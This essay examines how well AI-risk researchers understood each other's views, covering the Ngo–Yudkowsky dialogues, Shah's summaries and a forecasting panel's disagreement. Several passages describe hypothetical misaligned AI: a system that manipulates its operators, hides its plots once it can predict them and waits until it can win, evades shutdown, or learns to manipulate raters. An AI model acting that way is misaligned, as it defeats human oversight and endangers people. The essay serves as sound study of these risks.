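Ngo hoped that AI systems would do most of the work of aligning their successors. He thought a system that only solved intellectual problems might be safe because it wouldn't need to have goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty of the work makes a system dangerous, whatever its builders call it.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the need for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. (His stock example, which he says he doesn't plan to carry out, is to build tiny self-copying machines that melt the world's graphics chips.) Planning such an act in a complicated world requires foreseeing obstacles and finding ways around them. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism", meaning choosing actions for their predicted results, not the ethical theory. A system that is good at it can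 treat people as one more obstacle. Training a system to have the useful half of this skill without the dangerous half would be like training an AI to drive red cars very well but not blue ones. Yudkowsky thinks the first good driver of red cars that training finds will probably drive blue ones too, though he doesn't think separating the two is impossible.

Ngo replied that GPT-3 could already reason a little without pursuing much of anything. He argued that people want power partly because they evolved in places where power helped them survive, and that developers needn't train an AI under those conditions. He also thought an AI might do excellent research for a few hours and then lose track of what it was doing, if nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky granted some of this. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would drop everything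 else and pursue that, because a narrow theorem-prover might be much safer. But he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only proofs.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again three days later, Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans without pursuing goals, since the part of the brain that recognises objects doesn't pursue any. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo predicted a problem with training, because people can only reward plans that look good to them, so the system may learn to please its reviewers instead of making good plans. Yudkowsky replied that even if training went perfectly, the system would still be producing plans that steer the world towards a chosen result. He attributed the consequentialism to the task rather than the system, writing "it's the work you're trying to do", and said that a time machine with no mind could produce the same plan. He compared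 asking for a planner without this consequentialism to asking for "nonwet water".

Ngo had named something Yudkowsky does worry about, but it didn't answer this question. He did better when Yudkowsky asked him why an AI doing scientific research would be riskier than one proving theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof, and Yudkowsky accepted this as one factor. Ngo's next guess, that science requires knowledge of the real world, was close to Yudkowsky's second factor, that science involves making up hypotheses about the world. Yudkowsky then supplied a third, that a scientist has to plan experiments. Ngo had to guess before he heard Yudkowsky's answer, so the exchange tested his understanding more directly than most exchanges between the camps do.

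### Homework without exercises

Yudkowsky doubted from the start that talking would be enough. He said he'd had little luck explaining this idea to anyone, and that people might have to work through examples until they noticed the same structure in many places. "I have not figured out the homework exercises", he added. He recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned that a medium with a refractive index polarises the light it reflects, but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight coming off water. He also compared his listeners to inventors of perpetual motion machines who, when talked out of one design, return with a more complicated one in which the mistake is harder to find.

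He says he needed three examples himself. Human intelligence and evolution weren't enough, and he understood the idea only when he wrote a time travel story in which history had to stay consistent, so that events reached a fixed end without anyone planning them. Later he asked other people to imagine a paperclip-making AI as a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. He thinks this didn't work because they hadn't done the earlier exercises.

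Another possible exercise is to design an agent that lets people press its shutdown button but doesn't try to make them press it. Each design fails, and the student is supposed to see why. But students have to work with agents that maximise expected utility, a mathematical quantity, and Yudkowsky complained that they then propose to build an agent that doesn't maximise it, having learned something about the mathematics without seeing that it describes any agent that is good at getting results.

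Yudkowsky and Ngo did get through one exercise together. Ngo proposed a planner that only considers hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be slightly safer, then asked him to imagine giving it a description of the real world as its next hypothetical. The planner would then produce plans for the real world, though nothing inside it had changed. Ngo said they were getting closer to the same page. He agreed that such a planner can be very similar to an AI that acts on its own plans, but thought the two can be quite different in some cases. He wondered whether training could make a planner spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of nanotechnology that spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. They ended up agreeing that the two systems can be very similar,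 but still disagreed about how much the remaining difference might help.

The follow-up discussions, recorded by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, contain a more encouraging story. Jaan Tallinn, an audience member who wrote a long commentary on the debate, recalled a well-known AI researcher who had dismissed the control problem as science fiction that treated machines like people. Tallinn showed him a small grid world in which a program searches exhaustively for the best outcome and can change the state of its off button. Afterwards the researcher dropped that objection and asked instead why anyone would give an AI the wrong goals. Tallinn thought the example had worked because it didn't require the researcher to imagine being an AI. This is one anecdote, told by the person who gave the demonstration, and the researcher had only moved on to his next objection.

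Tallinn also checked his own understanding by trying to think of a program to match each of the five kinds of system Yudkowsky had described, which ranged from one that only repeats what worked before to one that hides its thoughts from people who can read them. He matched the first four to programs he knew, such as a game-player that searches through possible futures. He said he could imagine the fifth in the abstract but couldn't yet code an example, so he found the limit of his understanding without Yudkowsky having to point it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the fifth was much harder to specify.

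### What counts as an accepted restatement

Ngo's written summary of the second day includes the central claim in the dispute, that a strong search is dangerous in itself, whatever the details of the planning process. Yudkowsky corrected several phrases around that sentence but did not change it. This is only weak evidence that Ngo understood the claim, because he had copied the sentence almost word for word from Yudkowsky's messages. Noah Smith's memorised answers have the same weakness, although Ngo was only trying to be accurate.

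Yudkowsky did object to the next sentence, in which Ngo called the time machine thought experiment "particularly helpful". He said he had only attempted an explanation, and that most readers hadn't understood it. He was puzzled that Ngo kept treating whatever he had just mentioned as the key to his view, and connected this with a "failure of many EAs to pass the MIRI ITT". ("EAs" are effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the work on AI risk.) He suggested, admitting this was uncharitable, that people find it comfortable to picture MIRI as obsessed with a strange idea. Ngo explained that he had emphasised time travel because Yudkowsky had said it made the idea click for him.

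The restatement that pleased Yudkowsky most came from Soares, who asked readers to imagine a start-up plan that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. Whoever wrote it, the plan must include ways of dealing with whatever competitors do. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors, and so must keep refocusing and redirecting itself. People who try to shut an AI down are like the fog, and people who try to change its goal are like the mirrors, so they are asking for a beam that overcomes every kind of interference except theirs. Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY", though he added that he already knew why the point was true. His approval shows that the analogy was faithful, but not that it could teach the idea to someone who didn't already have it. Shah soon provided some evidence on that question.

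### Shah's summary

Shah had read the September logs and wanted to describe them in his newsletter. Shah and Yudkowsky began by email in November, with a draft that Yudkowsky and Ngo checked. Yudkowsky's corrections were much like those he had made to Ngo's summaries:

| Writer | First wording | Yudkowsky's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Alignment techniques "will not be good enough" | They aren't on course to be good enough |
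| Ngo | Consequentialism is "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping | It is one concept that some people have had trouble with |
| Ngo | It will be very hard to constrain a general search | "I don't currently see how to" constrain it |
| Shah | The "main argument" for pessimism | An argument that he chose for Ngo |
| Shah | Expect catastrophe unless people find a way to constrain an AI's goals | Expect catastrophe by default |
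| Shah | Safe, narrow AI that does alignment research is plausible but unlikely | It is "just not plausible" |

Most of these corrections concern emphasis or certainty, not how the argument works. Yudkowsky insisted that he was describing what would happen on the present course, and that "will not be good enough" amounted to giving up. Soares thought this distinction mattered, but also thought Yudkowsky should accept "you can't" as a reasonable short form of "you can't by default, and there isn't time to learn how". Shah could also defend his use of "plausible", since Yudkowsky had told Ngo that something similar was "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". The summary published in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) replaced the "main argument" with "His argument in this dialogue".

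In his next exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky argued that optimists stay optimistic by never describing anything in detail. They picture their helpful AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He challenged Shah to say concretely what a safe AI could do for alignment research. Shah suggested that it could label the parts of a neural network in words people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another system misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected people to try such things. He said better tools for looking inside an AI might show that it was planning to kill everyone, but wouldn't provide a way to make it stop.

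Shah observed that they evidently agreed on this. Both expected AI to help with this kind of work, but they differed about how hard the rest of the problem would be. Shah in turn found stories of doom vague about how an AI would acquire bad goals, so Yudkowsky sketched an example. In it, a descendant of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns from video games, text and robots until it notices that people affect its tasks, and starts to manipulate them the way it would deal with an enemy in Super Mario. Tallinn, who was following the conversation, later wrote that this had felt like more tangible progress than the abstract discussion.

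### One slogan, two readings

Shah first took Yudkowsky to mean that any plan capable of building nanotechnology is dangerous, regardless of who wrote it. That seemed obviously false to him, since a planner with good motives could write a safe one. He asked whether he or Yudkowsky, with greater intelligence, would really be unable to plan how to help an alien civilisation in a way that let the aliens correct them. Soares said he could help aliens but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky said he could help the Babyeaters, aliens from his fiction who eat their young, on their own terms if someone paid him enough, but otherwise he wouldn't want to. Their answers showed Shah that he had misread the claim.

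Shah then wrote that he had misunderstood the claim. He now took it to mean that reading an AI's plan before carrying it out doesn't make people any safer, because a superintelligence with bad goals would choose a plan that convinced them and still served those goals.

Nobody in the log confirmed the new reading, and it differs slightly from what Soares wrote in September, when he called a sufficiently powerful plan scary "regardless of its source". The two can be reconciled, because any plan that reliably steers history must contain ways of getting past obstacles, whoever writes it. What it steers towards depends on the writer's aims, and Soares had mentioned that the target was a separate matter. Shah had read the laser analogy, which Yudkowsky thought very good, but still misunderstood the claim it was meant to explain. A reader could have approved Shah's summary line by line without noticing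 the mistake. It became clear when Shah asked a question whose answer depended on which reading was correct.

Soares also gave Shah something close to an explicit ideological Turing test. He asked what he or Yudkowsky would say is still hard if developers decided that an AI should work out what people really want, instead of following a list of values. Shah answered that the developers would still have to make the AI care about this target. They couldn't train it on the target directly, because nobody can write the target down. Even if they could, the AI might learn a different goal that matched the right one in training and diverged from it later. Opaque networks, commercial races, poor public understanding and a lack of time would make all this worse. Soares called the answer "Passable", though Shah had left out that the first serious mistake tends to kill everyone. Soares was the right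 kind of judge because he holds the view himself, but he knew the answer was Shah's and had been explaining the subject to him all day.

The last question was harder to settle. In mid-November Shah complained that whenever he asked why an AI would have bad goals, he heard what an AI with bad goals would do. He called this circular and listed four arguments that he could supply himself:

- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good ones.
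- The feedback people give an AI is unlikely to describe the right goal, and small errors could be fatal.
- An AI with bad goals might behave well until it could afford not to.
- Humans, the one known example, don't share the "goal" of the evolutionary process that made them.

Yudkowsky answered more than three months later. His first group of reasons was about evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who pursue other goals, such as building Moon rockets. He expects something similar from AI, the "sharp left turn" that Soares also predicts. His second was that human ratings contain systematic errors, so even an AI that learned them perfectly would learn to value manipulating the raters. Shah's list includes counterparts to both groups, in less detail. Because Shah wrote his list first, this is the best evidence in the logs that a sceptic could supply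 Yudkowsky's reasons. It isn't conclusive, because Yudkowsky had mentioned the evolution example to Shah about a week before Shah wrote the list.

### Following the argument without sharing the confidence

Shah told Yudkowsky that he could usually nod along with each part of the argument. He agreed that anyone who wanted to guarantee safety would have to solve each of the problems, but he didn't see why failing to solve them meant nearly certain death. He wondered whether Yudkowsky and Soares had a "Murphy bias", assuming the worst will happen unless someone can prove that it won't, though he said this was an uncharitable way to put it.

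Yudkowsky's reply to Shah was about experience. He wrote that people who have never built a rocket think something unusual has to go wrong for it to explode, when in fact a rocket explodes unless its builders get everything right. Founders and engineers, he said, usually start out hopeful, fail, and become pessimists. He described himself as a time-traveller from a future in which alignment had turned out to be hard, trying to warn people who insisted on learning it for themselves. He also returned to security mindset, and said he didn't know how to change people by talking if they couldn't see the warning signs.

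This conveys Yudkowsky's attitude vividly, but gives Shah little reason to adopt it. Soares pointed out that the optimists actually think AI might not be one of those cases, since many things turn out to be easy and nobody remembers them. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they watched their ideas fail. The bet fell through because nobody would survive the failure Yudkowsky had in mind.

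Ngo ran into the same difficulty. He thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one very abstract idea, and Yudkowsky replied that this might be what it would "feel like from the inside to not get an abstraction". That may be true, but the inventor of a bad abstraction could say it too. In a later comment, Ngo said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's consequentialism was any better defined than the financier George Soros's theory of "reflexivity", and asked for advance predictions based on Yudkowsky's idea. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He compared his idea to probability theory, which people trust as a tool for reasoning, not because someone once used it to predict something like the planet Neptune. Ngo agreed that such tools exist, but he still needed some way to tell whether Yudkowsky's idea was one.

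By the end, Ngo had moved about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. He credited most of that to Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. He found the ideas about intelligence, which had taken up most of the first two days, not too implausible but not strong enough to support the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them. After the second day he had written that he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's view, "if not the actual details and texture". He advised others to stop debating the view and try to inhabit it deeply enough to derive its conclusions themselves.

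In Collins's terms, Ngo was recommending immersion. Nearly seven hours of typed argument is very little compared with the decades Collins spent among physicists, so the theory of interactional expertise wouldn't predict that Ngo would become fluent. But neither he nor Shah was new to the subject, and by the end both could restate much of the argument. They still lacked Yudkowsky's confidence, and readers can't tell from the logs whether more time would have given it to them or whether the argument doesn't justify it.

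### The same test in the other direction

In these debates with Yudkowsky, the other researchers did nearly all the restating of opposing views. On the first day of their exchange, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position, and Yudkowsky answered, "I'm not sure I could summarize your position in a non-straw way." He couldn't see why Ngo thought that proving theorems had much to do with saving the world. Shah later suspected that Yudkowsky wasn't clear about Shah's beliefs either, and blamed this partly on the format, in which Shah had asked most of the questions.

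Yudkowsky tried to describe an opposing view in a debate with Christiano and Cotra about whether AI would arrive suddenly. Christiano and Carl Shulman expected fairly smooth progress, partly because large, sudden jumps have been rare in other technologies. Yudkowsky imagined them at the dawn of humanity, using the heights at which various animals fly to calculate whether any species could ever leave the atmosphere. He wrote that this might not be their view, but "if so I don't understand how not".

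Ajeya Cotra, who was explaining Christiano's side, said the comparison with other technologies relied only on a narrower assumption, that when many people work hard to improve something, one of them rarely finds a trick that improves it enormously. She also noticed that the two sides were using the Wright brothers' first flight differently. Yudkowsky used it to represent the arrival of human-level AI, while Christiano used it to represent an early breakthrough such as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, which had to be followed by years of investment before the technology changed the world. Yudkowsky said he could imagine writing replies in her terms but would never think that way himself.

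Betting might have avoided the problem, and Cotra reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. But each man thought his own view fitted the present world perfectly well. Yudkowsky expected that if he pointed to a trend, both of them would predict that it would continue.

### Writing the list unprompted

In September 2021, Yudkowsky proposed a stricter test than restatement while answering Tallinn, who had asked how an AI would go from plotting openly to hiding its plots. In the exchange, which Bensinger and colleagues published, Yudkowsky said an AI might at first plot where its operators can see it. Once it could predict how they would react, it would hide its plots, and careless operators would congratulate themselves on fixing the problem. The AI would then wait until it was almost certain to win.

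Yudkowsky said he could have written most of this in 2005 or 2010. He had kept the answer back as a "validation set", a machine learning term for examples withheld from training and used later to test a system. He wanted to see whether anyone else in the field would come up with the same ideas without prompting, which he considered very different from being able to "recite them back". He ended the test by publishing the answer because, he wrote, "Nobody was going to pass my holdout set".

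He applied the same standard to a whole document in June 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a catalogue of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that reading the list and agreeing with it doesn't show that someone can do important alignment research. To show that, they would have to be able to write it from scratch, unprompted. He was still the one writing it, which he took as a sign that almost nobody else could.

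Yudkowsky's test measures whether a researcher notices dangers that nobody has asked about. An ideological Turing test misses this because its contestants only answer other people's questions. Ngo and Shah did well when Yudkowsky or Soares questioned them, but that doesn't show that they would have thought of the questions themselves. However, someone who could write a particular list may still not do so, perhaps because they think other problems are more important, think these ones are already well known, or prefer to work on a solution. Anyone who disagrees with Yudkowsky about which dangers matter will fail his test, however well they understand him.

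Christiano replied along these lines later that month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or pedagogy, rather than a contribution other researchers should have prioritised. He said ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge already described at least ten difficulties comparable to the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of them were the same. If that is right, other people had passed a version of the test, but Yudkowsky hadn't recognised their work because it didn't look like his.

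Christiano also argued that someone with a real intuition should be able to get predictions or arguments out of it, even if they can't explain where it comes from. Yudkowsky has sometimes met this standard and sometimes not. He told Ngo that in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had expected AI to generalise across subjects with less specialised design than Hanson expected, and that GPT-3 had gone even further in that direction than he had argued. But he also said he had been surprised that AI became much more capable without improving itself. The first prediction supports his general picture of intelligence, but neither outcome is much evidence about whether good behaviour will fail to carry over when abilities do.

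In the same reply, Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for the people who disagreed with him. A commenter said Yudkowsky had admitted this himself. Yudkowsky made no such general admission in his exchanges with Ngo, Shah and Christiano, though his remarks about Ngo's and Christiano's positions come close. Each remark was about a particular view at a particular moment, and could mean either that he had missed something in the view or that he had examined it and found little there.

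In September 2022 someone proposed a prize for transmitting MIRI's worldview, which might have funded the exercises that Yudkowsky couldn't devise. It seems to have remained a proposal. Judges of such a prize would need a way to tell whether entrants had conveyed the worldview, and the conversations suggest that approving summaries wouldn't be enough. The judges could ask entrants' students new questions of the kind Yudkowsky put to Ngo, and compare the answers with ones MIRI's researchers had written in advance.

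### Rehearsing Robin Hanson

In 2024 Liron Shapira tried something similar with a single opponent, Hanson. Shapira hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and largely shares Yudkowsky's fears, while Hanson thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone soon. Before debating Hanson, Shapira studied his writings and interviews, then played him in a practice debate against a partner who argued that AI would probably be disastrous. Shapira called this an ideological Turing test. He debated Hanson soon afterwards, so he could compare his imitation with Hanson's own arguments.

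Shapira judged that his preparation "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". Most people are less modest about how well they understand an opponent, and they have weaker grounds for their opinion, since Shapira had publicly committed himself before he heard what Hanson would say. But he was still assessing his own performance. Shapira and his practice partner were also both worried about AI, so neither could point out when Hanson would never put something that way, and more reading wouldn't have fixed this. If Shapira had sent Hanson the recording of the practice debate before they met, Hanson could have told him which answers were wrong, and they could have spent the real debate on the ones he had got right.

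## A panel of forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

Shapira practised with a partner who shared his fears, but in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, had 22 people talk for eight weeks with people they disagreed with. It recorded how far their forecasts moved.

The project was a response to criticism of a tournament the institute had run the year before. In that tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and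 that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics were 11 people from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who were expected to give more than 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

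Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Sceptics had more to read, including Karnofsky's series of essays *Most Important Century*, and most of them attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts. They also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Most discussion between the groups took place in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls. Across 11 pairs, that is a little over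 three hours of moderated conversation per person, less than half of what Ngo and Yudkowsky had in two days.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the 33 most promising into questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and developed four questions meant to take about an hour each. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated how likely each person should think catastrophe is if the answer was "no".

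They scored the questions in two ways. "Value of information" is how much the answer should change one person's forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. "Value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts.

The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake.

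Yael, from the concerned group, gave a 22.9% chance of catastrophe and a 31.5% chance of a "yes" from METR. A "yes" would raise Yael's forecast to 30.5% and a "no" would lower it to 19.4%. The probability-weighted average of these two forecasts is 22.9%, the same as the original forecast. They should match, because anyone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. The expected size of the change is (0.315 × 7.6) + (0.685 × 3.5), or about 4.8 percentage points.

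Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and the chance of METR's "yes" at 15%. Blake's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 0.22% after a "yes" and fall to 0.196% after a "no". The gap between the two people's forecasts would grow from 22.7 points to about 30.3 after a "yes" or shrink to 19.2 after a "no". To weight these outcomes, the researchers combined the two people's probabilities of a "yes" into one figure of about 22%. Simple averaging gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to differences between small probabilities, and reported 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%.

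Even this small reduction depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's estimate of 31.5%, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only because the combined probability of a "yes" is lower than Yael's. The two would come closer mainly if METR found nothing and Yael became slightly less worried.

Other pairs responded differently, but this question was the best available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the concerned group's starting median was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%.

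| Event by 2030 | Chance of "yes", concerned | Chance of "yes", sceptics | Catastrophe forecast after "yes", concerned | Catastrophe forecast after "yes", sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
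| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, whatever the input | 10% | 5% | 8% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people who reasoned like its members would change their minds. If three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would become far less worried, but the median sceptic would not move. "They seem to think very differently to me", one sceptic explained. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply deferring to their peers. More likely, each group assumed that anything that could convince people it trusted would convince it too.

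### Almost no convergence

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had survived the arrival of humans, which could have come from the discussions. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

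People don't often change their minds completely in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had completed 13 joint projects with academic opponents. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a win for one side. When asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had new experimental results to argue over, while the AI panelists had only each other's reasons and two months of news.

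### Testing for misunderstanding

Rosenberg and colleagues set out to examine four explanations for the disagreement, the first of which was misunderstanding. Besides the summaries on the calls, their main evidence on misunderstanding was a final survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They compared the arguments each group gave for its own side with those the other group gave for that side.

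The lists were similar. Both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. As reasons for concern, both mentioned rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless, and "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and avoid shutdown. Blake slipped into the other side's voice, writing "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding" before complaining that the sceptics had no good answer to instrumental convergence.

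Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as the cause. They judged the similarity themselves, and neither group graded the other's summaries. They also pooled the answers, so a group could produce a complete list even if each member knew only part of it. There was no similar survey at the start, so nobody can tell how much the participants learned from the project.

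The differences between the lists may matter more than the overlap. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. Teshi, a concerned participant, had written during the project that sceptics list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same for the steps that lead to survival. With four independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives 94%.

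This omission doesn't prove that the sceptics had missed the point, since they were asked for the best three arguments and may have thought this one weak. Blake had heard it, because a concerned participant called Wesley said on a call that the future could go many ways and "very few of them leave humans alive". The survey quotations also include only one concerned participant making the argument, and very briefly.

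Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to name caution about terrible outcomes, even improbable ones, as a good reason for worry. A person can accept that reason and still think catastrophe very unlikely. Their answer resembles steelmanning, since the sceptics had found a case for concern that made sense to them, but their opponents emphasised a different one.

The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but never directly asked whether the other side understood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants added that their opponents were misunderstanding them. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be "a relevant level of understanding that is deeper" than an ability to summarise, and that it might take longer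 to reach.

### A slow world or a fast one

Differences about the next few years explained little of the disagreement, since resolving any single crux would remove only about 5–10% of it. The groups also agreed that AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and long delays before anyone put new systems to use. The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being, over the next thousand years:

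| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. As Blake put it, "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

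A commenter on the institute's summary offered a simpler explanation for the concerned group's reliance on theory. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. If so, the two groups might swap styles of reasoning in a debate where the sceptics were predicting something new. The researchers would like to find out whether the difference carries over to other subjects.

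Their definition of catastrophe may also have hidden some agreement or disagreement. Another commenter, who worried about AI taking control, thought that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected would meet that definition, because an AI in charge might keep the economy growing and leave many people alive. The researchers had checked a milder outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the gap remained, with medians of 32% and 1%.

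### Understood but not believed, or not understood

These results may mean that the two sides understood each other and still disagreed. The sceptics had read the other side's essays, questioned its experts and reproduced most of its arguments, and they had reasons for rejecting those arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary went further, concluding that a complicated argument is probably not a good one if it fails to change careful people's minds after many hours. Others objected that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism. The commenter replied that the tournament's superforecasters, whom the institute had not chosen for scepticism, hadn't changed their views much either.

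On the other reading, the participants learned the arguments but not the intuitions that make them persuasive. A sceptic could write "instrumental convergence is likely" in a survey without ever having found the idea compelling in a new case. Three hours of calls and a forum about forecasts also provide far less immersion than Collins describes. Much of the sceptics' 80 hours went into reading and forecasting, neither of which would have exposed them to the other group's shop talk.

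The study is strong evidence against the idea that sceptics hadn't heard the case for AI risk. But it can't show which of these two readings is right, because it tested the participants' knowledge of reasons, which is one of the lower grades of understanding. In a harder test, each participant would predict how the other side would react to something new, before anyone on that side had answered.

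The panel's own questions would have worked well as a test of whether each camp understood the other. One was about a language model that never describes violence. A "yes" would have cut the median concerned forecast to 8% but would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast. Several concerned participants explained that this minor-sounding question mattered because it also required a sound theoretical demonstration that the model could never describe violence, which would mean that researchers understood such models far better. A sceptic who predicted this fall and the reason for it would have shown a better understanding of the concerned camp than one who could only list its arguments.

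Such a test needs a fair standard, because members of a group may not predict each other's answers well, or even repeat their own. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of catastrophe if AI caused two deadly incidents of increasing size by 2030. When the group later spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17%. A sceptic should only have to predict a concerned participant's answers as well as another concerned participant does.

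To distinguish between the two readings, researchers could then randomly assign some sceptics to spend several months working among alignment researchers, and some alignment researchers to spend as long among superforecasters. Both groups would take the prediction test and give private forecasts before and after. If their predictions became as good as an insider's but their own forecasts did not change, a lack of understanding would not explain the disagreement. If the people whose predictions improved most also moved their own forecasts furthest towards their hosts', that would support the second reading. Some of that movement might come from a wish to agree with new colleagues, so the researchers should collect forecasts again some months after the placements end.

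### What has happened since

The first scored results come from the tournament that preceded the panel. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI had improved faster than either group expected. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

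The assumption that the world changes slowly did badly there, but it would have done well on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk, so we can't use these results to decide which side of the panel to trust about 2100.

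Nobody seems to have published a scoring of the panel's own cruxes or polled its 22 members again. One crux looks settled in substance, because AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group had expected the result to change its estimate of the risk much. The median sceptic's estimate would have risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median would have been a few percentage points lower after a "yes" than after a "no".

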